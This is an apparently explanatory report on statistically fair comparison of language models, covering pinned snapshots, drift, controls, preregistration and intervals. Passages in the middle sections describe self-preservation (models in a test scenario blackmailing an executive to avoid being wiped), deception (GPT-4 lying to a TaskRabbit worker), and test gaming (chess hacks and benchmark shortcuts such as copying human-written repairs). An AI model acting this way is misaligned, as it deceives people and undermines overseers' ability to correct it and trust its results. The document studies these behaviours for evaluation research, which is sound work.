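# How to run a fair comparison of language models: fixed snapshots, neutral controls, balanced order, blinded scoring and uncertainty intervals

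## What a model comparison measures and how it goes wrong

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions and follow instructions. Companies compare models before they pay for one, and developers compare a new version with the old one before they release it. They usually put the same questions to each model, score the answers and report one number per model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats such a test as an experiment and argues that the field has largely ignored what other sciences know about analysing and planning experiments. This matters because a gap between two scores may not come from a difference between the models. It can also come from luck, the wording of the prompt, the habits of the person who scored the answers, or an update that the provider made partway through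 the test.

The rest of this report uses one invented example. A user asks Model B about a point of history, and B supports its answer with a journal article that does not exist. The user has also worked with Model A, cannot remember it doing this, and wonders whether B makes up references more often. So the user writes 200 questions, five on each of 40 topics, and asks each model every question five times, which gives 1,000 answers per model. A makes up a reference in 120 answers (12%) and B in 170 (17%). The user also pairs answers from A and B to the same question and asks judges which they prefer.

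An *item* is one question or task in the test, and a *run* is one independent attempt at it by one model, so the example has 200 items and 2,000 runs. The *trace* is the record of a single run, including any reasoning the model wrote down and any actions it took. The *arms* are the conditions under comparison. Here they are Model A and Model B, but an experiment can also use the same model in both arms and change a line of the prompt. A *judge*, either a person or another language model, scores the answers. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the terms tasks, trials and graders for items, runs and judges.

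"Model A" also needs a precise definition. A *snapshot* is a fixed, named version of a model. Many providers also offer an *alias*, a name that they can point to a newer version, so the same name may refer to one model in March and another in May. The *system under test* is everything that produces the answer: the snapshot, the system prompt (standing instructions that reach the model before the user's question), the surrounding software, the settings and the servers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), warns that two providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. It therefore asks evaluators to record the provider along with the model version.

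### Why a score is an estimate

A model generates text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose an answer begins "an article in the Journal of", and the model gives "Economic" a 40% chance and "Medieval" a 30% chance. One run may continue with "Economic" and the next with "Medieval", and the rest of each answer builds on that word. The first run may cite a real article and the second an article that doesn't exist.

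A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly the model picks each token. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory the same prompt should always give the same answer, but in practice it often does not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this to the way servers process requests from many users in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order affects the result. For example, adding 0.1 to a very large number and then subtracting the large number gives zero, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. These differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely.

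Setting the temperature to zero is a poor remedy for other reasons too. Some models don't let users change the temperature; *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports this of OpenAI's GPT-5. Where users can change it, Miller advises against lowering it merely to steady the scores, because doing so alters the behaviour being studied. Measuring how a model behaves at its ordinary settings requires testing it at those settings and accepting the variation in its scores.

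Each question therefore has its own rate. Model B might make up a reference nearly every time on one question, half the time on another and never on a third. Nobody can observe these rates directly. The user sees five draws from each, and the invented 17% is the average of those draws. If the user repeated the test with the same questions and model, the figure would probably be a little different.

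Statistics can be used to estimate how different two models are. The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that results from chance in sampling. It can be used to calculate a *95% interval*, a range made by a method that covers the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. For a test with plenty of questions, the interval extends roughly two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so a score of 30% with a standard error of two points gives a range of about 26% to 34%. The 95% is the success rate of the method over many repetitions. Any single interval either contains the true value or misses it, and the person who computed it cannot tell which.

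Miller illustrates the use of uncertainty intervals with a made-up comparison of two models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought looks better on the scores alone because it leads on two of the three tests. The intervals show that only Galleon's lead on the remaining test is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Chance, bias and change

Chance variation is the easiest kind of error to reduce, because chance errors fall on both sides of the true rate and nearly cancel over enough runs. If a model has a 50% chance of making up a reference each time it answers a question, ten runs will usually produce between two and eight made-up references, a range so wide that it is almost useless as a measurement. A thousand runs will give a rate between 47% and 53% about 95 times in 100.

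Bias shifts a score in one direction, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a judge that misses some cases and raises false alarms on others will bias a score. Suppose a judge catches 80% of the answers with a made-up reference and wrongly flags 5% of the answers without one. If a model's true rate is 10%, the judge will report 12.5%, made up of 8% from correct catches and 4.5% from false alarms. The score will be around 12.5% with 200 questions and almost exactly 12.5% with 200,000, where the uncertainty interval will be very narrow and will exclude the true value. Having the same judge score everything again doesn't remove the bias either. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) makes this point formally for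 judges that are themselves language models.

A bias that affects both models alike only partly cancels out in the comparison. If the same judge scores a second model with a true rate of 20%, the reported rate will be 16% from correct detections plus 4% from false alarms, or 20%. A real gap of ten points has shrunk to seven and a half. A judge who treats the models differently does more damage, because this can create a gap where none exists. For example, a judge who expects B to invent sources might check B's references harder and catch 95% of B's inventions but only 80% of A's. If both models have a true rate of 10%, A will then score 12.5% and B will score 14%.

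Chance and bias are harder to separate than these examples suggest. An evaluator generally settles on one prompt wording and one judge, and another sensible choice of either would have changed the score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats such choices as a source of variation that averages out over several wordings and several judges. Adding questions does not reduce this variation, so in a study with a single prompt and a single judge it acts like bias. A bigger test makes the problem worse in one respect, because an interval computed from the questions alone narrows around a score that a different judge would have changed.

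A change in the system during the test is a separate problem, because the study no longer has one fixed value to estimate. If the user reaches a model through an alias, the provider may point the alias to a new version halfway through the test. If the old version makes up references in 10% of its answers and the new one in 20%, the test gives a rate of 15%, which is wrong for both. More runs don't fix this, and a longer study gives the provider more time to make another change. The effect on a comparison depends on timing. If all of A's runs take place in one week and all of B's in the next, the effect of any server change in between looks like a difference between A and B. A model's behaviour can also change without a new version. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists bugs in the serving software and changes in a provider's configuration among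 the possible causes, and warns that they are hard to spot in overall scores.

### These 200 questions, or questions like them

Even in a study free of bias and change, researchers must choose what the score is meant to describe, which is called the *target of inference*. The target may be performance on the exact questions in the test, or performance across the wider population of similar questions they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*.

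The same data give different uncertainty intervals for a claim about the tested questions and a claim about the pool they came from, because only the second claim has to allow for chance in which questions were picked. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes this noise from the noise that comes from answering the same question again, and gives an example where only the choice of questions adds noise. Two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and each always gives the same answer to the same question. One gets 50 right and the other 52. The second model is certainly better on those 100 questions, since repeating the test would give the same scores. But on a fresh 100 questions from the same pool, either model's score could easily change by five because the new set suited it more or less well. A lead of two questions is therefore very weak evidence that the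 second model is better on the pool as a whole.

In the running example, both kinds of chance affect the result, since answers vary from run to run and questions vary in difficulty. More runs per question reduce only the uncertainty from the first. With unlimited runs, the interval for these 200 questions would shrink to a point, but the interval for the population of questions they represent would narrow only to a certain width, and reducing it further would require new questions. A test can therefore show a clear difference between two models on its own questions without showing one for that population.

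The right target depends on the purpose of the test. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, argues for the exact items when the test itself is of interest, as when someone reports a score on a published benchmark or audits a fixed bank of questions. A repeat of that evaluation would use the same questions, so variation between them is not a source of error. Wang thinks most tests are meant to measure an underlying ability, in which case the choice of questions is a source of error. Wang's view fits the user in the example, who wants to know how Model B behaves on questions like the 200 in the test. The next question the user asks will almost certainly not be one of them.

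Generalizing beyond the test questions widens the interval and also requires the assumption, which Miller states openly, that the questions were drawn at random from a large unseen population. People rarely choose test questions that way. The user wrote these questions, presumably on familiar topics, so the result applies to other questions only to the extent that they are similar. Questions on the same topic also tend to be easy or hard together, so five questions on one topic provide less information about the population than five questions on five topics.

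The table shows how each of these errors could enter the comparison of A and B, and which step of the experiment deals with it.

| Threat | Kind of error | Step that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| The user noticed B's made-up reference because it was striking | Bias | Turn the transcript into a question with a fixed measure, and answer it with new data |
| A provider updates a model during the study | Change | Name a snapshot and run both arms over the same period |
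| A *cue*, such as a warning about false sources, seems to work when any added text would have done the same | Bias | Compare it with a *neutral cue*, text of the same length, place and form without the content under test |
| Too few questions or runs to reveal a real gap | Chance | Choose the numbers of items and runs in advance |
| Judges favour whichever *candidate*, meaning one of the two paired answers, comes first | Bias | *Counterbalancing*: show each model's answers equally often in each position |
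| The judge knows which model wrote the answer | Bias | *Blinded scoring*: withhold the model's name and the arm |
| The user takes a lucky gap for a real one | Chance | Report a 95% interval for the difference, with its target of inference |

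## From one striking transcript to a question that can be tested

The user suspects Model B because of one trace, in which it cited a nonexistent article. That trace shows that B can make up a reference, at least with that prompt and those settings. It doesn't show how often B does this, what caused it that time, or whether A does it less.

### The arithmetic of a single case

Suppose the user sends B one question, once, and gets a made-up reference. The standard exact method for a 95% interval excludes any rate of made-up references that would produce a result this high less than 2.5% of the time. It excludes a rate of 2%, for example, because a single run would then contain a made-up reference only 2% of the time. The interval therefore runs from about 2.5% to 100%, so B might make up a reference rarely or every time it is asked this question.

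Even this interval assumes that the user picked the run before seeing the answer, but people usually find striking transcripts by reading many answers and remembering the strange ones. If a model misbehaves in 1% of its answers, someone who reads 300 of them has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one case. That case will look just like one from a model that misbehaves half the time.

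A search can also make two identical models look different. Suppose A and B both make up references in 1% of their answers, and the user has read 300 answers from B but only 30 from A (all invented figures). The user has a 95% chance of having seen B make up a reference and a 26% chance of having seen A do it. The chance of having seen only B do it is about 70%.

### Apes, a horse and a hired worker

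Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI *scheming* has relied too heavily on cases like this. Scheming means that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want from it. The group, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach human language to apes.

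Attempts to teach apes sign language produced striking anecdotes. Washoe, a chimpanzee whom Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught American Sign Language, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. A gorilla named Koko learned more than 1,000 signs. But the researchers were close to their animals, recorded the most impressive feats and didn't ask how often a sensible combination would turn up by chance. Washoe may have named the swan, or she may have made one sign for the water and another for the bird.

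Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, began as an enthusiast and named his own chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. He recorded Nim's sessions and counted the signs. *Can an ape create a sentence?*, which he published with three colleagues in 1979, covers more than 19,000 of Nim's multi-sign utterances. The counts looked encouraging at first because some signs tended to appear in particular positions, a pattern that memorisation could not explain. Then the team studied the videotapes and saw that the teacher's previous utterance had prompted most of what Nim signed. Despite the large sample, they had missed this because, according to Columbia Magazine, they had watched the chimp so intently that they overlooked the teacher. The magazine also reports that Terrace later found similar prompting in films of Washoe and Koko.

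Summerfield and colleagues liken this to Clever Hans, an early 20th-century horse that seemed to do sums by stamping out the answers. His trainer unknowingly cued his responses. A user can also cue a model without realizing it. Someone who already distrusts B might press it for "a specific journal article, with page numbers" while asking A an open question, then blame B for a difference that came from the wording.

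Summerfield and colleagues find that many claims in research on scheming rest on anecdotes, and that many studies lack a hypothesis or a control condition. They also object that researchers seldom define what would count as scheming, and describe models as having beliefs and intentions when the results don't justify it. Their best-known example is a widely repeated story about GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023. In the story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs), and lied to the worker by claiming to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit, and that the model could not browse the web, so a researcher did it for the model.

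They also write that the transcript is not public, which is only partly right. *The TaskRabbit example*, by ARC Evals, which ran the test, gives an annotated transcript but omits the exact wording of the prompts. It confirms that the model's instructions were to hire a human and included a TaskRabbit login. When the model later met another CAPTCHA, it planned to hand the puzzle to a second copy of itself, but the researcher replaced that step with one that directed it back to the worker. The model did come up with the lie itself. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote that it should make up an excuse, and then claimed to have a vision impairment. The transcript is good evidence that GPT-4 could invent a lie to keep a task going, but not that it would have thought of hiring someone, and it doesn't show how often the model would lie in the same position.

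Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who worked on four of the criticised papers, welcomed the critique and accepted much of it. He defended existence proofs, which show that something can happen at all, and argued that the need for controls depends on the study's purpose. He considers controls critical for claims about *propensity*, or how likely a model is to do something in practice, because a researcher can get almost any behaviour out of a model by asking for it. For claims about *capability*, one demonstration may be enough if the behaviour is too sophisticated to happen by accident, though he warns that researchers can easily overrate its sophistication. Controls matter least in *red-teaming*, where testers try to break a system, because a single violation is enough to refute the claim that a model always follows its rules.

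Summerfield and colleagues grant that anecdotes can reveal risks and worst cases, but they deny that an anecdote reveals a tendency. A tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be a cheat or may have misjudged one ball, and only the player's other calls can settle which. Hubinger agrees that nobody should infer how often a behavior occurs from an existence proof. They disagree about whether it is right to describe a model as wanting or believing things. Hubinger thinks it is, because models can usefully be understood as playing characters that have wants and beliefs. Summerfield and colleagues answer that playing a gangster on stage doesn't show how an actor behaves at home.

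The user's question, "Does B make up references more often than A?", doesn't depend on who is right about that. It is about propensity, and for questions about propensity both sides ask for counted rates and a fair comparison.

### Whether the written reasoning explains the action

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a striking transcript often includes a stated motive. In one Anthropic test scenario, a model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. Alex learns that the executive who will wipe it at 5 pm is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him, and their reasoning includes lines such as "My primary goal is survival." A reader naturally concludes that the model blackmailed the man to survive.

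Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether sentences like that one affect the decision. They took four models whose reasoning is open to inspection and collected 20 traces from each that ended in blackmail. They then worked through the traces a sentence at a time:

1. Choose a sentence, keep everything before it, and delete the sentence and everything after it.
2. Let the model continue from that point 100 times.
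3. Have another language model sort each ending into one of six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.
4. Keep the continuations in which the new sentence has a different meaning from the deleted one, and compare their endings with those that follow when the original sentence stays in.

If blackmail is about as common either way, the sentence made little difference. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures the gap between the two sets of endings. It is zero when their proportions are the same and grows as the proportions differ more.

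This procedure is flawed because models repeat themselves. If you delete "My primary goal is survival", the model may write "I must prevent the wipe" three sentences later, so the idea is still there. Macar and colleagues therefore searched each continuation for its closest match to the deleted sentence. If the match was close enough, they cut the text there and resampled, repeating this until the idea no longer appeared. The number of rounds this takes is the sentence's *resilience*. They then recalculated the sentence's effect using only continuations in which the idea never returned.

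Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after roughly one to four rounds. Removing them entirely changed the endings only slightly, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. If the calculation uses natural logarithms, that is a shift of two to four percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome that happens half the time. Sentences in which the model formed a plan, such as emailing the executive about his affair, had more influence. The simpler version of the test, which let deleted ideas return, gave all types of sentence roughly similar importance, so it would have hidden this difference.

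The team also inserted sentences that the researchers had written to discourage blackmail, and these had little effect on how often it happened. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at that point sometimes eliminated it. An evaluator who pastes a sentence into a trace and sees no change may therefore have learned only that text that doesn't fit doesn't affect the model.

A trace can also omit something that did affect the answer. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. They chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points, and for each they picked a trace that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening of each trace into a prompt with no hint.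 The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The bias had built up gradually over many ordinary-looking sentences, so someone checking the trace for a single false step would probably not have found one.

Macar and colleagues call the self-preservation result a null finding and do not claim that it is conclusive, since a model's internal processing may differ from what it writes. The blackmail tests used one scenario, and all 20 traces per model ended in blackmail, so they show what mattered within such traces but not why other runs ended differently. The method also takes a lot of computation. A trace of 100 sentences needs 10,000 continuations before any of the repeat rounds, and 20 such traces need 200,000. Users can't apply it to a model whose reasoning is hidden or that can't restart from the middle of its reasoning. For most comparisons, it is more practical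 to treat the stated motive as a guess and test it by changing the prompt.

### Turning the transcript into a test

The user should first record how they found the transcript, including how many answers they had read from each model, which prompts came before this one, whether they had been trying to catch B out, and which version and settings were in use. Without knowing how many transcripts were searched, nobody can tell whether the behaviour is common or the user happened to find a rare case.

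The next step is to rerun the same prompt, each time in a fresh conversation. The original run stays out of the count because the user selected it for its result. If B makes up a reference in 6 of 20 new runs (invented figures), the exact 95% interval is about 12% to 54%, so the error is clearly more common than one run in a hundred. If B makes up no references in 20 runs, the rate on this prompt could still be as high as 17%, but the user has less reason to go on. The reruns test only one prompt, chosen because it went wrong once, so they can't support a claim about B in general.

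The user needs a hypothesis and at least one rival explanation. The hypothesis is that B makes up references in a larger share of its answers than A. An obvious rival is that B cites references more often. Suppose A gives references in 600 of its 1,000 answers, 120 of which include a made-up one, and B gives references in 850 of its 1,000, 170 of which include a made-up one. Both models then make up references in 20% of the answers that cite anything, and B's higher total comes entirely from citing more often. B would still expose the user to more false references, but the remedy would be different. The user can tell the two explanations apart by recording whether each answer contains any reference. If the hypothesis is about the effect of a line in the prompt, the test also needs a neutral control.

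The outcome needs a definition strict enough for two people to apply it in the same way. Summerfield and colleagues give a cautionary example from a study in which models played chess against a strong program and sometimes hacked the game. The study counted it as a hack when a model tried to rewrite the position on the board, which one model attempted in 74% of games. It also counted unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but an unexpected move may just be a bad one. For references, the user has to decide whether a real article with the wrong year counts as made up, and what to do with a book that no catalogue lists.

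#### Fixing the plan in advance

*Preregistration* means recording the hypothesis, the items, the exclusions and the analysis before collecting the data. It matters because anyone searching through data has many chances to find something. The user's questions cover 40 topics. If A and B are equally reliable and the user tests each topic separately with a 5% risk of a false alarm, about two topics will seem to show a difference. A report that mentions only those two will mislead readers even if every number is correct.

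*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) provides a template to follow and studies the same behaviour as the running example. Naboulsi asked whether *post-training*, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant, makes models fabricate citations. He wrote 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine. A third were about well-known works, a third were about real but obscure works, and a third had no correct citation. Before querying any model, he froze the questions and published their *hash*, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. He also registered his hypotheses, exclusion rules and statistical formulas.

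His scoring rules settle the kinds of cases that cause arguments later. An answer counts as fabricated if it contains any fabricated citation, and as honest if it contains no citations. A real work with the wrong year is an ordinary error, while a real title attached to another work's authors is a fabrication. He excluded answers whose citations nobody could verify, then repeated the analysis with those citations counted as fabricated and found that the exclusion had not affected the result.

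Naboulsi had registered a prediction that post-training would raise fabrication most on obscure works. Across 12 versions of open models, fabrication on questions about those works rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% at the final stage. Without a registered prediction, a researcher could easily have presented that rise as a success. But it was not reliably steeper than the rise on well-known works, so Naboulsi reported a null result. He had planned to test 23 versions and calculated that the smaller study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he had registered. Adding three more versions raised the chance to 83%, and the result was null again.

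A registered plan can contain mistakes. Naboulsi's plan accepted any citation that a database lookup had marked as real, but when he checked 20 of these by hand, only 12 were correct. He had the citations at risk of this error judged again and reported every main result both ways. Compared with asking only for an equally long answer, asking for citations raised fabrication in post-trained models by 28.4 percentage points with the correction and 12.6 without it. The effect appears either way, but its size depends heavily on the scoring. The study's main weakness is that Naboulsi labelled all the hand-checked citations himself, so nobody knows whether a second person would have agreed.

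The word "preregistered" covers records of different strength. An entry in a public registry is hard to alter unnoticed. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) uses the term for timestamped files in the project's own records, and states that no outside registry holds them. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each analysis, which is useful when work mixes planned and unplanned ones. "Pre-registered" means that the thresholds were frozen before the run, and "rule before running" marks a later idea whose interpretation was fixed before its result came in. "Exploratory" and "pilot" mark the looser work. One preregistered test in that paper produced a gain of 6.4 points against a bar of 8.25, and the verdict is "unclear". If the bar had been set after the result, it would have been tempting to call the gain an improvement.

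#### Testing on fresh items

The test should not include the question that started the investigation or any question the user tried while looking for more cases. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Propensity Inference* that this kind of search creates false effects. They wanted to know what makes models act against their users' wishes, but their first scenarios typically produced no such behaviour, so they had to adjust the scenarios until it appeared.

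Suppose a researcher writes 100 versions of a scenario in which someone threatens to replace the model, and runs each version five times. The model misbehaves in 10% of runs whatever the version. There is still a 58% chance that at least one version will show misbehaviour in three or more of its five runs. The researcher picks that version, removes the threat, and runs it again. Misbehaviour drops to around 10%, as it would have with the threat left in, because the first result was high by luck. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, and here it makes the threat appear to have caused the misbehaviour.

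Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by testing each adjustment on randomly chosen versions of a scenario and randomly chosen models, so that the search did not favour the condition they expected to matter. They then collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. They still caution that scenarios tuned to produce bad behaviour may be a poor guide to ordinary use, which fresh runs can't fix.

For a comparison of two models, the simplest protection is to divide the questions at random before starting. The user can explore with one part and leave the other unopened until the plan is final. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) describes a strict version, in which the test questions stay sealed until after the freeze and the analysis program stops if anyone has changed a registered file. The user in the running example would need only a dated plan in a public registry and 200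 questions they have never put to either model.

### Reading transcripts to find faults in the test

Transcripts are still worth reading, because a broken test can produce wrong scores, and the scores alone seldom reveal the problem. When a model fails a task on every attempt, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends assuming that the task or its scoring is probably at fault before concluding that the model can't do it. Evaluators have to read the transcripts to find out which explanation is right.

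*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) found many such faults in widely used tests. In CORE-Bench, a test of whether models can reproduce published research, one task told the model to run three programs and report the labels on the resulting graph. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 opened the plotting program, read the labels in its code and submitted them without running the programs. Another task asked for the colour of a line and marked "light blue" wrong because the stored answer was "blue". In SWE-Bench-Verified, where models repair faults in software, some models found the human-written repair in the project's history and copied it. The "light blue" error makes a model look worse than it is, and the two shortcuts make it look better.

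A single transcript can be decisive here, because the claim is that a fault exists. Showing that faults are rare takes more reading. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 75 transcripts without a fault are enough to rule out a fault rate of 5% or more, if human readers catch 80% of the faults they meet. The reasoning is the same as for the 300 transcripts above. If 5% of transcripts had a fault, the readers would have a 4% chance of finding a fault in each transcript, and 75 in a row without a find would happen less than 5% of the time. With an automated reader that catches only half of the faults, the number rises to about 120. Mohl and colleagues built their own automated readers on language models. One version caught 70% of the cases in which the answer had leaked, and another caught 42%. Both also flagged transcripts that people judged to be sound, so a person still has to check what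 they flag.

The user should do this reading on the exploratory questions, before freezing the plan. It might reveal a real article that the scorer marked as invented because the author's name has an accent. Someone who finds that fault after seeing the scores will be tempted to fix the errors that hurt the favoured model and then stop looking. If a fault is found late, the fair repair is to correct the rule, rescore every answer from both models, and report the result before and after the change.

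## Keeping the model fixed for the length of the study

Collecting 2,000 answers may take days or weeks, and a provider can change a model in that time without telling anyone. To guard against this, the user first calls each model by a name that the provider promises will keep referring to the same version. These promises have gaps, so the user also has to check during the study that the models still behave as they did at the start.

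### What a model's name promises

Programs usually reach a hosted model through an *API*, an interface that accepts prompts and returns answers, and each request names a model. On Anthropic's API, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 is a snapshot with its date in the name. The shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version.

A model name without a date can be a fixed snapshot rather than an alias. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, names from the Claude 4.6 generation onwards have no date but are fixed, so claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself the snapshot. OpenAI's names can be harder to interpret. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version so that "performance and behavior remain consistent", but its list of "snapshots and aliases" contains only gpt-6-astra, and the name doesn't show which of the two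 it is.

OpenAI's chat-latest is an alias. OpenAI's *Changelog* records a release or update under that name on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026, so a study that used it from mid-May to mid-August would have tested four versions. The description of what the name points to also changed, from the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT in June to the latest model for paying Plus and Pro users in August.

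A model's name can stay the same while the system behind it changes. Anthropic promises not to change the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the configuration behind an existing name. It doesn't promise this for the servers, including the software that routes requests, the safety filters and the code that picks tokens, and it warns that updates there occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI has made similar changes. On 13 March 2026 it fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 processes images, kept the name, and told developers that some results might improve. Anyone halfway through a study of how well GPT-5.4 reads charts would have ended up with data from two different systems.

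Providers also retire fixed snapshots. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but preview models may get only about two weeks. Safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these notice periods. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 on 11 December. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, after which requests to the old name fail.

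### Early evidence of drift

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same tasks to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code. The code inside the marks may have been just as good, so the second fall may reflect the scoring method as well as drift in the model.

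Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, followed four GPT models for 18 months, up to December 2025. They kept the prompts and test set the same and asked for the band gap of various compounds, a property that helps determine how well a material conducts electricity. Each model's prediction error deviated from its average over all the dates by at most 9% for GPT-4, 13% for a model they had trained further on the task, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o.

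These percentages have no uncertainty intervals, and each is the most extreme value in a series. Some deviation would appear even if nothing had changed, and the largest would tend to grow with the number of dates. The 43% is harder to attribute to chance, since Venugopal and colleagues trace it to a change on OpenAI's side on 20 November 2024, when the error moved sharply within a day. Records like this can't show whether the model name was switched to a new version or something changed while the name still referred to the same version. Telling these apart requires using a name that is fixed to one version.

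### Changes behind a fixed name

Huang (2026) did so with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a supplement to *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, a study of how a question's format changes models' answers to moral dilemmas. Huang compares answers from June and August 2026 to matching questions, sent under the same model name, with the same settings and through the same software.

When written reasoning was switched off, one measure of bias roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091. This measure tracks how far the order of the options affects the answer, and zero means no effect. Another measure, which tracks the effect of asking whether the model opposes an action instead of whether it approves, was −0.273 with reasoning on and off. If Huang had combined the two measures into one score, much of the change would have been hidden.

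The model's use of reasoning changed more. At low effort, it wrote out some reasoning in 59% of runs in June and in none in August. The reasoning returned when Huang asked for maximum effort, but it then appeared in every run and came to about 80% of June's volume, so the new condition could not replace the old one. The model also began refusing two questions about animals that it used to answer.

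Huang's results help show whether these changes are drift or ordinary noise. When the same prompts went to Claude models two to four weeks apart, between 97.5% and 98.8% of the answers matched. For a GPT model, only 85.6% matched after a few days, so each model needs its own baseline. The finding that bias halved comes from just 11 matched groups of questions, though two larger comparisons found falls of 41% to 48%. We can conclude that the bias fell, but not exactly how much. The loss of reasoning is too large to be noise.

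Nobody outside Anthropic knows the cause. Anthropic advises users who see unexpected changes in a model whose name hasn't changed to suspect an infrastructure update first. Huang found no notice of such an update, and argues that "minor differences" poorly describes a model that stops reasoning at a given setting.

### The software around the model

People often test a model through a program such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which adds its own text to each request. Huang intercepted these requests and found that, by default, Claude Code added a system prompt of 17,766 characters and descriptions of 30 tools to every question. OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, sent a prompt of 21,335 characters. None of this text related to moral dilemmas. Switching off optional features removed most of it but not all, and a later release of one of the programs changed how it numbered messages. A study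 can therefore keep the model fixed and still have its prompt change when the software updates itself.

In *Toward Agentic Governance*, Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) showed models a forum post and a comment challenging it, asked how the original poster would reply, and counted how often the model chose no reply. On posts from r/buildapc, a Reddit community about building computers, Claude Code chose no reply 32% of the time under its default alias, "opus", which led to Opus 4.6 even though 4.7 was already available. With the version pinned to Claude Opus 4.7, the rate was 7% to 11%, whether the request went through Claude Code or straight to the API.

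The 32% comes from only 40 cases and has a margin of about 15 points either way. Even the bottom of that range is above 11%, so a real gap is likely, but its size is very uncertain. The gap was close to zero on Moltbook, the other forum in the study.

Zhang and colleagues attribute about 2.5 points of the 25-point gap to the change of snapshot, 12.5 to the software around the model and 10 to its default system prompt. They call this a diagnostic partition and warn that the parts are not statistically separable, since each rests on about 40 cases. More seriously, by their own account, the 32% and the 7% came from the same software with the same system prompt, and the pinned version declined about as rarely inside Claude Code as outside it. The split can be right only if the software and prompt affected Opus 4.6 strongly and Opus 4.7 hardly at all, and 40 cases are too few to establish that.

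Their comparison of two OpenAI models is stronger evidence that versions differ, because it used the API directly and had far more data. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differed by 27.9 points across nine communities. The difference was 50.3 points on r/Showerthoughts but only 3.3 on r/buildapc, so a user who checked for a version change only on the latter's topic would have seen almost no difference.

### Pinning and logging

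The user should therefore pin everything that could change an answer or its score. *LLM Code Smells*, by Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), lists unpinned model versions among nine poor coding practices, but in an experiment the user needs to pin more than the version.

| Part of the system | Fix before the first run | Record with every run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider and snapshot | Name requested, name returned, date and time |
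| Settings | Temperature, length limit and reasoning effort | Values sent and amount of reasoning produced |
| Instructions | System prompt and wording of the question | The full text sent, or its hash |
| Software | Version of each program and tool, with automatic updates off | Version numbers, errors and retries |
| Judge | Snapshot, instructions and settings | The same details as for the models under test |

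Sending every setting explicitly is safer because defaults vary between versions. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, for example, it announced that reasoning effort would now default to medium. An evaluator who had left that setting blank and then moved to the new model would have changed both the model and the reasoning effort.

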